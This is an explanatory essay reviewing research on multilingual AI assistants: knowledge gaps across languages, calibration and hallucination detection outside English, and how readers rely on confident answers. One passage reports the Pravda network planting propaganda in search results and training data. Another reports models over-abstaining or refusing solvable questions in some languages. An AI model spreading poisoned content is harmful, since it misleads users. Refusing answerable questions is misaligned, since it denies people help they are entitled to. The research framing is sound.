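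Lu and colleagues blame most errors on recall, Bafna and colleagues on expression, and Kang and colleagues on understanding. Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks they studied. Misreading a condition in a maths problem leads to a wrong answer, while translating a single word is mostly a matter of expressing it. The zinc question is easy to read and its answer is a number, so the assistant is most likely to fail at recall. A question about how to prepare oral rehydration solution would depend more on expression, because the answer has to name each ingredient, quantity and step correctly.

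### Whether larger or reasoning models close the gap

Larger models know more facts, but the share they transfer across languages isn't much larger. When Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, transfer improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about seven points. Overall success kept rising, mostly because the larger models knew more facts in the articles' own languages. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026), a newer test in five languages, also found that larger models transfer knowledge better but that the gains shrink with size.

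Newer models score higher. Google Research's web page on the test, *ECLeKTic*, reports an overall success of 52.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 points above Gemini 2.0 Pro. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from better transfer between languages and how much from knowing more facts to begin with.

Reasoning before answering doesn't remove the gap either. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five open reasoning models on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo. They used a statistical model to separate the effects of question difficulty, the model's reading ability in each language, and the relationship between the question's language and the fact's original language. A model was 12 to 13 points more likely to answer correctly if those two languages shared a script. Once they took script into account, it made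 no significant difference whether the languages were related, or even the same.

Names are part of the problem. A monastery whose name is well known in Cyrillic may have several Latin spellings, and the model may not connect any of them with what it learned. When Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the key name in its original spelling, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points for questions in a different script and 0.5 points for the rest. The gain is small, so most of the script effect must have other causes.

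Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so script shouldn't stop an assistant from using what it learned in English. How well the model understands Swahili matters more. In the same analysis, a reading score ten points lower was associated with accuracy about ten points lower. Amharic speakers face both a different script and a model with a weaker grasp of their language. All five models date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller in the leading assistants of late 2026.

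### What web search changes

Web search can supply a passage that a model cannot recall, but only if someone has written it and the search finds it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, web search raised scores on local questions by only a few points.

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models use pages they are given. Each model received two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The facts tested were too recent for the models to have learned in training. When the English article merely lacked the fact, GPT-5.5 and the other large models found it in the other article about equally well whichever language the question was in. English pages can presumably fill gaps for a Swahili speaker in the same way.

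When the two articles contradicted each other, the models mostly followed the one in the language of the question. In one version of the experiment, the English article had the true fact, and the researchers inserted a false one into the other article. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 76.5% of the questions in English but only 20.4% of the same questions in the other languages.

If a Swahili page recommends five days of zinc and an English page from the World Health Organization recommends ten to fourteen, an assistant may well repeat the Swahili page's advice. The danger is probably smaller here than in the experiment, where the two articles looked equally trustworthy, because a model may remember the correct duration and may give more weight to a health authority than to an unknown site. When a model has no reason to prefer either page, it would do better to report the disagreement than to pick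 the one in the user's language.

Bad material can also fill search results more easily in a small language. A data void is a topic on which a search finds few or no reliable pages, so anyone who publishes on it has little competition. Lawfare explains that a false story repeated by many fringe websites can fill such a void and end up in chatbots' answers.

The best-known attempt to do this is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that some of this material is in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Planted text could therefore affect what a model learns in training as well as what it finds when it searches the web.

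The measured effect on answers has been modest so far. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on false claims the network had spread, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the claims. The network's sites were cited in 34 answers, almost always when the prompt concerned an obscure detail that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good information rather than successful manipulation. However, the two are hard to separate, because a shortage gives planted stories the chance to appear in answers.

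In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found sources linked to the Russian state in 18% of 300 chatbot responses about the war in Ukraine. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. It differed little between languages, but all five languages tested (English, Spanish, French, German and Italian) have extensive news coverage of the war.

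Alyukov and colleagues used only English prompts, so neither study covers a language with few reliable pages on most subjects. Someone selling a fake cure could probably dominate the search results in Somali with a handful of pages. A badly translated Wikipedia article can fill a void just as well, without anyone intending harm.

### Answering through English

A developer can also have the assistant translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. The AIEP farming services already translate Swahili questions into English. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this method helps when models answer from memory. It compared the method with answering directly, with reasoning in the language of the question, and with a prompt that told the model to consider where the fact came from and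 choose a language to reason in. The table shows accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested.

| Language of the question | Direct answer | Reasoning in the same language | Through English | Through a language the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 64.4% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 74.9% |
| Hebrew | 49.4% | 62.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
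| Bengali | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 67.2% | 66.8% |

For French questions, reasoning in English was no better than reasoning in French. For Bengali questions, reasoning in Bengali added almost nothing, while reasoning in English added 17 points. Swahili is probably closer to Bengali in this respect, so an assistant that reasoned in English about the zinc question would be more likely to get it right.

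Reasoning in English helps less with local facts. On ECLeKTic, it raised accuracy by 9 points over a direct answer, while reasoning in the language of the question raised it by 6 and letting the model choose the language raised it by 15. Diskind and colleagues read cases in which English had failed and the model's choice had worked. They found that reasoning in English often produced a generic guess, while reasoning in the language of the place produced the actual detail. For a question about a land office in Tanzania, translating into English could therefore make the assistant less likely to recall the little it has learned.

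Translation can also introduce mistakes. A service that translates *saa sita*, Swahili for twelve o'clock, literally as "six o'clock" will answer a question the caller didn't ask, no matter how much its model knows in English.

Asking a question in many languages finds more right answers, but someone then has to recognise them. Diskind and colleagues had models answer the same question through each of 13 languages. On ECLeKTic, at least one of these answers was right 44 percentage points more often than the direct answer. The best method of choosing among them improved on the direct answer by only about 21 points. Some of the other right answers were lucky guesses, but a user who tries several languages has the same difficulty, because she may have the right answer on her screen without knowing which one it is.

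This is a problem of cross-lingual consistency, the extent to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Accuracy affects consistency because two correct answers always agree. Diskind and colleagues therefore calculated how much agreement to expect from the number of right and wrong answers alone. Combining answers from many languages produced six points more agreement than they had calculated.

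Consistency across languages doesn't guarantee truth, since a model can repeat the same mistake in each one. If the assistant answers "five days" in both Swahili and English, the second answer doesn't independently confirm the first. But if the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and a service could look for such differences automatically before it replies to someone who can't check the answer herself.

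### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

Two models can have the same accuracy in Swahili but need different fixes. Suppose a tester asks each model 100 questions in Swahili and in English.

| | Right in both | Right only in English | Right only in Swahili | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Model D | 71 | 4 | 2 | 23 |

Models C and D are both right 73% of the time in Swahili. C is easier to improve, although D looks fairer because its language gap is only 2 points, compared with 12 for C. Answering through English could correct up to 15 of C's 27 Swahili errors, but only up to 4 of D's. Most of D's errors concern facts that it also gets wrong in English. For these, D needs better documents to search or, failing that, should respond that it doesn't know.

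The tester can investigate C's 15 errors by asking it to translate each question into English. A bad translation points to a failure of understanding, which a better translation system could fix. If the translation is good, the tester can look at the model's reasoning, where it is visible. A correct answer in the reasoning but not in the reply suggests a failure of expression. Otherwise the likely cause is a failure of recall, which the developer could address by routing such questions through English or training the model to make better use of what it has learned in other languages.

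A wrong answer in English doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact. A model might miss the question about Brad Pitt's German voice in both Swahili and English and still get it right in German. For local facts, the tester should also ask in the local language. Bandarkar and colleagues noticed that answers to individual questions varied much more from run to run in low-resource languages, so a single wrong answer may be due to chance. Asking each question several times would show whether the model fails consistently.

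The comparison with English also complicates the test for honesty. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure. By that definition, an assistant that always says "five days" in Swahili and "ten to fourteen" in English has a different belief in each language. Someone who tested it only in Swahili would count its answer to the health worker as an honest mistake, and would not learn that the same assistant could have given her the right number.

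## Whether confidence matches accuracy in each language

An assistant that often gets the zinc question wrong in Swahili could still protect the health worker if it were less confident when it was likely to be wrong. It could then warn her, look for a source or decline to answer. But a developer who has checked this in English can't assume it holds in Swahili, because a model's confidence can match its accuracy in one language but not in another.

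### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester records how confident the model is in each answer and sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, the tester takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these differences, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, define it as

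ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *n*) × |acc(*B*) − conf(*B*)|

where the sum runs over the bins, |*B*| is the number of answers in bin *B*, *n* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions in English and the same 100 in Swahili. It gets 80 right in English and 60 right in Swahili, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero in English and 20 percentage points in Swahili. If the tester pools the two languages, the model's accuracy is 70% and its ECE is 10 points. With 900 English questions and 100 Swahili ones, and the same accuracy in each language, the pooled ECE would be 2 points.

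When expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated across languages together, errors in opposite directions can cancel completely. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every answer, and gets 95 of 100 questions right in English and 65 of 100 right in Swahili. It would be right 80% of the time overall, so its pooled ECE would be zero, even though its confidence would be 15 points too low in English and 15 points too high in Swahili. Calculating ECE separately for each language would show both errors.

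### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in this table gets 60 of 100 questions right in each language and has an ECE of zero in both.

| Language | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| English | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
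| Swahili | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |

If a developer had the model decline the English questions on which it is only 30% confident, wrong answers would fall from 40 to 5, and 45 of the 60 right answers would remain. In Swahili, the developer couldn't use the model's confidence to choose which questions to decline, so users would get either all 40 wrong answers or no answers.

Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, perfect separation scores 100 and no separation scores 50. The model in the table scores 81 in English and 50 in Swahili.

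In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found something close to this pattern in real models. They estimated a model's confidence in a claim by comparing the probability of its wording after a prompt that describes it as true (*q*₁) and after one that describes it as false (*q*₀). The evidence for the claim is log *q*₁ − log *q*₀, which a standard formula converts into a confidence between 0 and 1. An unusual word lowers both probabilities, so its effect mostly cancels out.

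They tested the method on true and false statements in eight languages, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. It was best calibrated in Hindi and Thai, the two languages with the least text, where its average ECE was about 6 points, compared with 16 in English. But it was worse at telling true statements from false ones in those two languages, with an AUROC of only 58 in Hindi and 60 in Thai, compared with 78 in English. The method seems to have given most Hindi statements a confidence near 50%, which is well calibrated when about half of the statements are true, but almost useless. The best of nine other methods reached an AUROC of only 64 in Hindi, so the weakness probably lies in the models.

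The low ECE also depended on that even mix of true and false statements. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90%, ECE rose from about 10 points to 40 at the extremes. Giving the method the correct share lowered ECE to as little as 4 points but did not improve AUROC. Since assistants are wrong more often in some languages than in others, a correction that works for English answers could be badly wrong for Hindi ones.

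Training can improve discrimination, though. Srey and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, so that its evidence for a Hindi statement matched its evidence for the English version, without needing to tell it which Hindi statements were true. Its AUROC in Hindi rose from 57 to 70.5, well short of 88 in English. They trained a separate add-on for each topic, so it is unclear how far the gain would extend to the mix of questions users ask.

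### Calibration outside English

The problem predates today's assistants. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, trained two early multilingual models on English examples and tested them in other languages. When the model XLM-R judged how the meanings of two sentences relate, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 7 points in English, 13 on average in the other languages and 19 in Swahili. ECE tended to be higher in languages with less training text and in those whose grammar differed more from English.

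Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in question answering. Across five models, average ECE more than doubled, from 7 points in English to about 18 in 11 other languages, while the share of wrong answers rose by about 70%. A user in one of those languages would therefore have got more wrong answers, and the models' confidence would have been a less reliable guide to accuracy.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, studied newer models from eight families in more than 100 languages. They point out that an earlier comparison by Xue and colleagues covered only five languages and used machine-translated questions. The table shows their results for two models on a human-translated version of MMLU.

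| | LLaMA3: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Aya: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 5 | 80 | 57% | 21 | 75 |
| French | 51% | 14 | 71 | 53% | 24 | 71 |
| Swahili | 32% | 24 | 61 | 31% | 32 | 58 |
| Yoruba | 27% | 8 | 58 | 26% | 30 | 61 |

LLaMA3's ECE was lower in Yoruba than in any other language except English, but its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it got hardly any answers right except by chance. Its average confidence must have been between 19% and 36%, within 8 points of its accuracy. An assistant that acted on such low confidence would sensibly decline nearly every question in Yoruba, but it could not identify the few answers worth giving.

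Overall averages would hide much of this. On a separate set of these questions, LLaMA3's ECE averaged 22 points across languages, but its average confidence (36%) was only 7 points below its accuracy (43%), so most of its calibration errors must have cancelled out in the overall figures. Aya, a model built to cover many languages, was overconfident in English as well as in the others, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%.

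AUROC was lower outside English in all eight families, and ECE was higher in seven. Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages, had nearly the same ECE in English (12 points) as in other languages (14), but its AUROC was 82 in English and 73 in other languages. Training on more languages may therefore bring calibration close to the English level before it does the same for discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

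A user normally sees only the confidence that a model puts into words. When Zhou and colleagues asked LLaMA3 to rate its confidence in its answers to open-ended questions, its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 27 points in English and 41 in other languages. The models were small, but a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA did no better on the multiple-choice questions, with an average ECE of 23.5.

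Most of the calibration figures for individual languages come from small open models, and the leading assistants are probably better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true odds. The questions covered spatial reasoning, mathematics, word lookup and things nobody can know, so the scores don't show how well these models' confidence matches their accuracy in Swahili.

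### Where training distorts confidence

Some of the miscalibration may arise in a model's last layers. Zhou and colleagues took each answer that LLaMA3 gave and measured its probability at earlier layers. In English, this confidence became steadily better calibrated up to the final layer. In most other languages, it was best calibrated after layer 24 of 32 and then got worse. They suggest that later training, done mostly in English, has adapted the final layer to English at the expense of other languages.

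They used this to correct the model's confidence without retraining it. For each language, they averaged the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the last one. This reduced LLaMA3's average ECE from 22 points to 6 and raised its AUROC from 64 to 73. The method requires a set of questions with known answers in each language, which many of the smallest languages lack. It also requires access to the model's internal layers, so developers can use it, but users and services that rent a closed model can't.

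Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can also distort confidence. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small models on public instruction datasets in high-resource languages and tested them on exam questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, accuracy stayed the same but confidence rose. On Global-MMLU as a whole, tuning Gemma2-2B on one dataset raised its accuracy from 33% to 37%, but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 5 points to 32.

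Label smoothing, a simple change to the training, prevented most of this. Ordinary training pushes a model to give the correct next word a probability of 100%. Label smoothing sets that target slightly lower and spreads the remainder over the other words. Gemma2-2B trained this way reached the same accuracy with an ECE of 4 points, and Huang and colleagues needed no text in Yoruba or any other low-resource language.

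These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found LLaMA3 underconfident outside English. The two groups measured confidence differently, which may partly explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues rescaled the probabilities so that the answer options added up to 100%, while Zhou and colleagues, at least in their analysis of layers, counted every possible next word. A model that gives some probability to words outside the options will look less confident by the second method. A reader comparing two ECE figures therefore needs to know what each study counted as confidence.

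### Whether detectors hold up better than models

A developer can also train a separate program, called a hallucination detector, to estimate whether an answer is false. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked whether these detectors lose as much accuracy in low-resource languages as the models they monitor.

They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions about the capital, country or official language of a place, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They also used multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU in the same languages except Urdu. Their main detector is a small neural network that reads the model's internal state as it produces the first word of an answer. They marked each answer right or wrong, trained the detector on 80% of the questions, and tested it on the rest. The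 table gives averages over the four models for one version of this detector.

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capitals:** accuracy of the models | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC, detector trained in the same language | 80 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| AUROC, detector trained in English | 80 | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| **Humanities:** accuracy of the models | 66% | 56% | 46% | 42% | – |
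| AUROC, detector trained in the same language | 76 | 73 | 66 | 62 | – |
| AUROC, detector trained in English | 76 | 69 | 60 | 60 | – |

On capitals, accuracy in Bengali was 49 points lower than in English, but a detector trained in Bengali lost only 9 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that models may contain signs of their own uncertainty even in languages where they often answer wrongly. If so, a model that gives the health worker the answer "five days" in Swahili might also contain a usable sign that the answer is doubtful.

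They compare the two drops by dividing one by the other, but accuracy and AUROC are on different scales. Accuracy on a question about capitals can fall to almost zero, while a detector that does no better than chance still scores 50. Measured from 50, the Bengali detector's score fell from 30 points to 21, a loss of 30%, which is still much smaller than the 64% fall in accuracy.

On the multiple-choice questions, the detector's advantage nearly disappears. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the model's accuracy on humanities questions in Bengali fell from 41 points above chance to 17, a loss of 59%. The detector fell from 26 points above chance to 12, a loss of 54%. This fits an explanation that Datta and colleagues offer for their main result. A detector chooses between two outcomes, while a model has to find the right word in a huge vocabulary, which is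 particularly hard in a language that was rare in its training data. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to choose among four answers, which is almost as simple as the detector's task.

The fall in accuracy on capitals is also somewhat exaggerated, because a program marked an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer, letter for letter. Datta and colleagues checked by hand 50 answers per language from the largest model. The program had misgraded 10% of the English answers and 18% to 20% of those in other languages, mostly by rejecting correct names with a different spelling. That model's measured accuracy in Bengali was 37%, so the true figure could be as high as about 55%.

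### Whether a detector works in a new language

A detector trained only on English answers was not much better than chance at judging Hindi, Bengali or Urdu answers about capitals. Even in German, its AUROC fell to 62. When Datta and colleagues trained a detector on all five languages together, it did nearly as well in each language as a detector trained on that language alone.

They explain this with a hypothetical detector that reads a single number from the model. In English, the number is around −5 for wrong answers and 5 for right ones, so a detector trained in English learns to classify answers with positive numbers as right. In Urdu, the number is around 10 for wrong answers and −10 for right ones. The right and wrong Urdu answers are just as easy to separate, but the English detector would misclassify almost all of them.

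The sign of uncertainty may exist in a new language, but someone has to find out what it looks like. For the questions about capitals, that took about 2,000 marked answers in each language. A developer could collect these easily enough in Swahili, but it would be harder in Kikuyu. A detector trained on capitals may also have learned which kinds of places the model gets wrong rather than a general sign of doubt, which would not help with a question about zinc.

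More recent results on transfer between languages are more encouraging. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a detector on French answers and tested it on other languages. For the model Qwen3 8B, its AUROC on open-ended questions was 82 in French and Spanish, 73 in Polish and 70 in English. Their detector may have transferred better than that of Datta and colleagues, which used only the model's final layer, because it could draw on all layers and relied mainly on the middle ones, which differ less between languages. But all six languages in the study have plenty of text, so Bengali and Urdu remain a harder test.

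Calibration did not always transfer along with discrimination. The French detector separated right answers from wrong ones as well in Spanish as in French, but its ECE was 20 points in Spanish instead of 12. A score of 70% therefore did not indicate the same chance of being right in both languages.

Some detectors need no marked answers because they ask the model the same question many times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of error. Datta and colleagues tested two of these with 20 answers per question. On capitals, their AUROC averaged 71 to 74 in English and 59 to 67 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored between 53 and 57 in Hindi and Bengali. A service could already use such a method in Kikuyu, but it would probably miss many errors, because it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, such as "five days".

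A detector may also pick up signs of uncertainty that the model doesn't express. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated in their translations with the uncertainty in their word probabilities and found no significant correlation. The health worker can't use uncertainty that the model doesn't state unless a developer builds a way to show it.

### Whether models abstain more where they know less

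Models are less confident in languages they handle less well, but often not by enough to match their lower accuracy. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) had models judge how hard texts were to read and rate their own confidence from 0 to 1. Their confidence averaged 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for others. It stayed high even for Greek textbooks, on which the models did poorly.

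In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), researchers explicitly allowed models to refuse tasks they could not do reliably. The models often tried anyway and produced text in the wrong language, poor translations or code that did not work. They also claimed to support languages whose text they could not reliably identify. An assistant's claim to speak a language such as Kikuyu is therefore weak evidence that it can.

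A higher rate of abstention doesn't show that a model knows its limits either. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. With an ordinary prompt, most models rarely flagged a problem as unsolvable. When the prompt warned that some might be unsolvable, multilingual models caught the unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they also rejected more solvable problems in French than in English, and more still in Greek.

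Models adapted to one language behaved differently. A version of LLaMA adapted to Greek flagged the most unsolvable problems in Greek, but it also raised more false alarms there. The adaptation seems to have made the model more likely to decline in Greek, but no better at recognizing when it should. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently refused most Chinese questions in the test by Chen and colleagues, possibly for a similar reason, but the overall abstention rate isn't enough to tell.

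Common scoring methods can miss this difference. *CausalAbstain* (2025) counts a decision as correct if the model answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong. By that rule, a model that would get only 30 of 100 Somali questions right can score 70% by declining all of them. A report on abstention should therefore state how many wrong answers and how many right answers the model withheld in each language.

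According to Kang and colleagues, the first study of abstention across languages was *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024). Its starting point was that existing methods work less well outside English. In its method, the model proposes an answer, comments on it in three languages related to the user's, and then decides whether to abstain. The idea is that commenting in a related language may expose a gap in what the model knows. But Swahili's closest relatives have even less text than Swahili, so comments in those languages might add little.

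### One cut-off for every language

The simplest way to act on confidence is to set a cut-off below which the assistant declines to answer or looks for help. Any cut-off has different effects in different languages if the same confidence level corresponds to different accuracy in each. With a cut-off of 75%, the assistant gives a Swahili answer at 80% confidence even if such answers are right only 60% of the time. If the model is underconfident in French, it may decline questions at 70% confidence that it would have got right 85% of the time.

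In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a small model passes its least certain questions to a larger one, using the same cut-off for every language. They pooled questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and passed on those where the small model's top two options were closest in probability. The share of questions passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. If the assistant had declined these questions instead, speakers of one language would have gone without an answer far more often than speakers of another.

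Passing on unequal shares of questions from different languages isn't necessarily unfair, because a model that makes more mistakes in Urdu should pass on more questions in Urdu. But low confidence was not always a good guide to which questions to pass on. As a predictor of errors that the larger model could correct, it had an average AUROC of 61 on reading tests and 71 on topic classification. On questions that required knowledge, the figure was 51, hardly better than chance, because the small models were often confident and wrong. Passing on an equal share from each language removed the disparity with little loss of overall accuracy, but it ignored any real difference in how often each language needed the larger model.

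A better remedy is to correct the model's confidence so that 80% means the same in every language. Temperature scaling does this by dividing a model's raw scores by a single number, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme. Yang and colleagues chose that number using questions in seven languages, and it improved calibration in other languages too. When Zhou and colleagues fitted one number for all languages, Aya's average ECE fell from 24 points to 15, but LLaMA3's rose slightly. The same correction worked for Aya because it was overconfident in every language, whereas LLaMA3's errors varied too much for one number to fix.

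Such a model needs a separate correction for each language, which may not take much data. Ahuja and colleagues used between 100 and 2,500 examples per language and often reduced ECE substantially. But temperature scaling leaves discrimination almost unchanged, because it rescales the confidence scores without changing which answers score higher. If the scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, then at the AUROC of 58 that Srey and colleagues found in Hindi, a cut-off that removed half of the false statements would also remove about 39% of the true ones. In English, where the AUROC was 78, it would remove about 14%.

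## Who relies on wrong answers, and who receives more of them

An assistant that expresses doubt protects the health worker only if she recognises the doubt. If it replied "I think it's five days", she might wait and ask the nurse, or she might read "I think" as politeness and stop the tablets on the fifth day. The number of wrong answers people act on depends on both how often an assistant is wrong and how they read its wording.

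### Reliance on confident wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured both. They began with the wording, using 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in parallel English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin versions. People had checked the Japanese translation by hand, while the other three translations came straight from Google Translate. Each prompt contained ten answered questions, five with a confident comment such as "I'm sure it's A" and five with a doubtful one such as "It might be B". The model then answered a new question and added its own comment.

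Three speakers of each language rated the certainty of GPT-4o's comments from 1 to 7. Rathi and colleagues counted 1 or 2 as weak ("It could be"), 3 to 5 as moderate ("I believe it is") and 6 or 7 as strong ("It is definitely"), and gave each comment the category that most of its ratings fell into. The raters agreed only moderately, and least in Mandarin. Programs trained on their ratings then labelled the comments of two Llama 3.1 models.

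The second part measured how people respond to such comments. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people who spoke both that language and English saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. Each question was followed by only the beginning of a reply, such as "It is most likely", without the answer. They could choose "Use the AI's response" or "I'll look it up myself later". Because the same people did the task in both languages, a difference between English and Japanese can't be due to one group being more trusting than the other.

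Overreliance risk is how often people rely on confident answers multiplied by how often confident answers are wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strongly worded answers | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Share of strongly worded answers that are wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

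In English, people relied on 66.34% of confident answers, and 11.26% of confident answers were wrong. In Japanese, the figures were 78.91% and 14.85%. Multiplying the two rates for each language gives 7.47% and 11.72%, so of 100 confident answers, a reader would act on about 7 wrong ones in English and 12 in Japanese. The error rate was 1.32 times as high in Japanese and the reliance rate 1.19 times as high, so the model's errors contributed more to the difference than readers' reliance did.

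The English error rate is uncertain because GPT-4o added a comment in the required form in only 29% of the English runs, compared with 77% of the Japanese ones, and Rathi and colleagues discarded the rest. The error rate and the reliance rate also come from different sets of questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That was necessarily true in the experiment, where nobody saw an answer, but a user who knows something about the subject would reject some of the errors.

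GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer confident mistakes, though readers' habits may change more slowly. Small models can be far worse. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 70% of its strongly worded Japanese answers, which gives an overreliance risk of 55%.

### Why hedging in Japanese did not protect readers

Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely hedge, using phrases such as "maybe" or "I think" to weaken a statement, while German and Mandarin speakers use more phrases that express certainty. GPT-4o followed these norms. It hedged 59% of its comments in Japanese but only about 4% in English, and 80% of its comments in Mandarin expressed certainty.

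The model warned Japanese readers more often, but this may not have made them safer, because the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Where sentences normally end with "I think", the phrase is a weak sign of doubt. People also relied more on Japanese replies with moderate or strong wording.

Overreliance risk leaves out most of this effect because it covers only strongly worded answers. Suppose a model hedges 5 of 100 answers in one language and 60 of 100 in another, and half of the hedged answers are wrong in both. If readers act on a fifth of the hedged answers in the first language and half in the second, they act on 0.5 wrong hedged answers in the first and 15 in the second, none of which count towards overreliance risk.

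Assistants usually answer in plain statements unless a prompt asks for something else. According to Rathi and colleagues, people tend to rely on a plain "The answer is..." more than on a strongly worded reply. The health worker would probably trust "five days" at least as much as "definitely five days".

Before an assistant uses a translated English hedge to express doubt in Swahili, someone therefore has to test how Swahili speakers react to it. Rathi and colleagues studied only high-resource languages, and they warn that the risks may differ in others.

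### When the user cannot look it up

The people in the experiment could always choose to look the answer up later, but the health worker cannot. That choice counts as safe in the measure because it adds nothing to overreliance risk. Without that option, she must act on the assistant's answer, rely on her own memory or do nothing.

If a user always acts on the answer because she has nothing better to go on, reliance rises to 100% and overreliance risk equals the error rate. For GPT-4o, that is 11.26% in English and 14.85% in Japanese. Both are higher than before, but the Japanese figure is now only 1.3 times the English one instead of 1.6, because differences in how people read the wording no longer affect reliance.

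If she sometimes goes by memory instead, her mistakes from memory count too. Let *r* be the rate at which she relies on confident answers, *e* the share of those answers that are wrong, and *f* the share of cases in which her memory is wrong. She acts wrongly in *re* + (1 − *r*)*f* of cases. Overreliance risk includes only the first term, *re*. The next table uses the measured values of *r* and *e* and an assumed value of one half for *f*.

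| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after relying on the assistant | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Wrong after going by memory | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Wrong in total | 24.3% | 22.3% |
| Wrong if she always relied on the assistant | 11.3% | 14.9% |

Japanese readers now make slightly fewer mistakes than English readers, although their overreliance risk is higher. A user who ignored the assistant would have an overreliance risk of zero but be wrong half the time. Users of Llama-3.1-8B in Japanese, however, would do better to ignore its confident answers, since 70% of them are wrong. For people who can't look things up, overreliance risk means little unless we also estimate how accurate they would be without the assistant.

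### What health workers believe about AI

Several studies have asked people much closer to the health worker's position what they think of AI. In *Examining Perceptions of Explainable AI with Community Health Workers in Rural India*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed 35 health workers in Uttar Pradesh a mock-up of an app that detects jaundice in newborns. The women had 14 years' experience on average, and most had never heard of AI. Many treated the app's output as a measurement, like a thermometer reading, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong".

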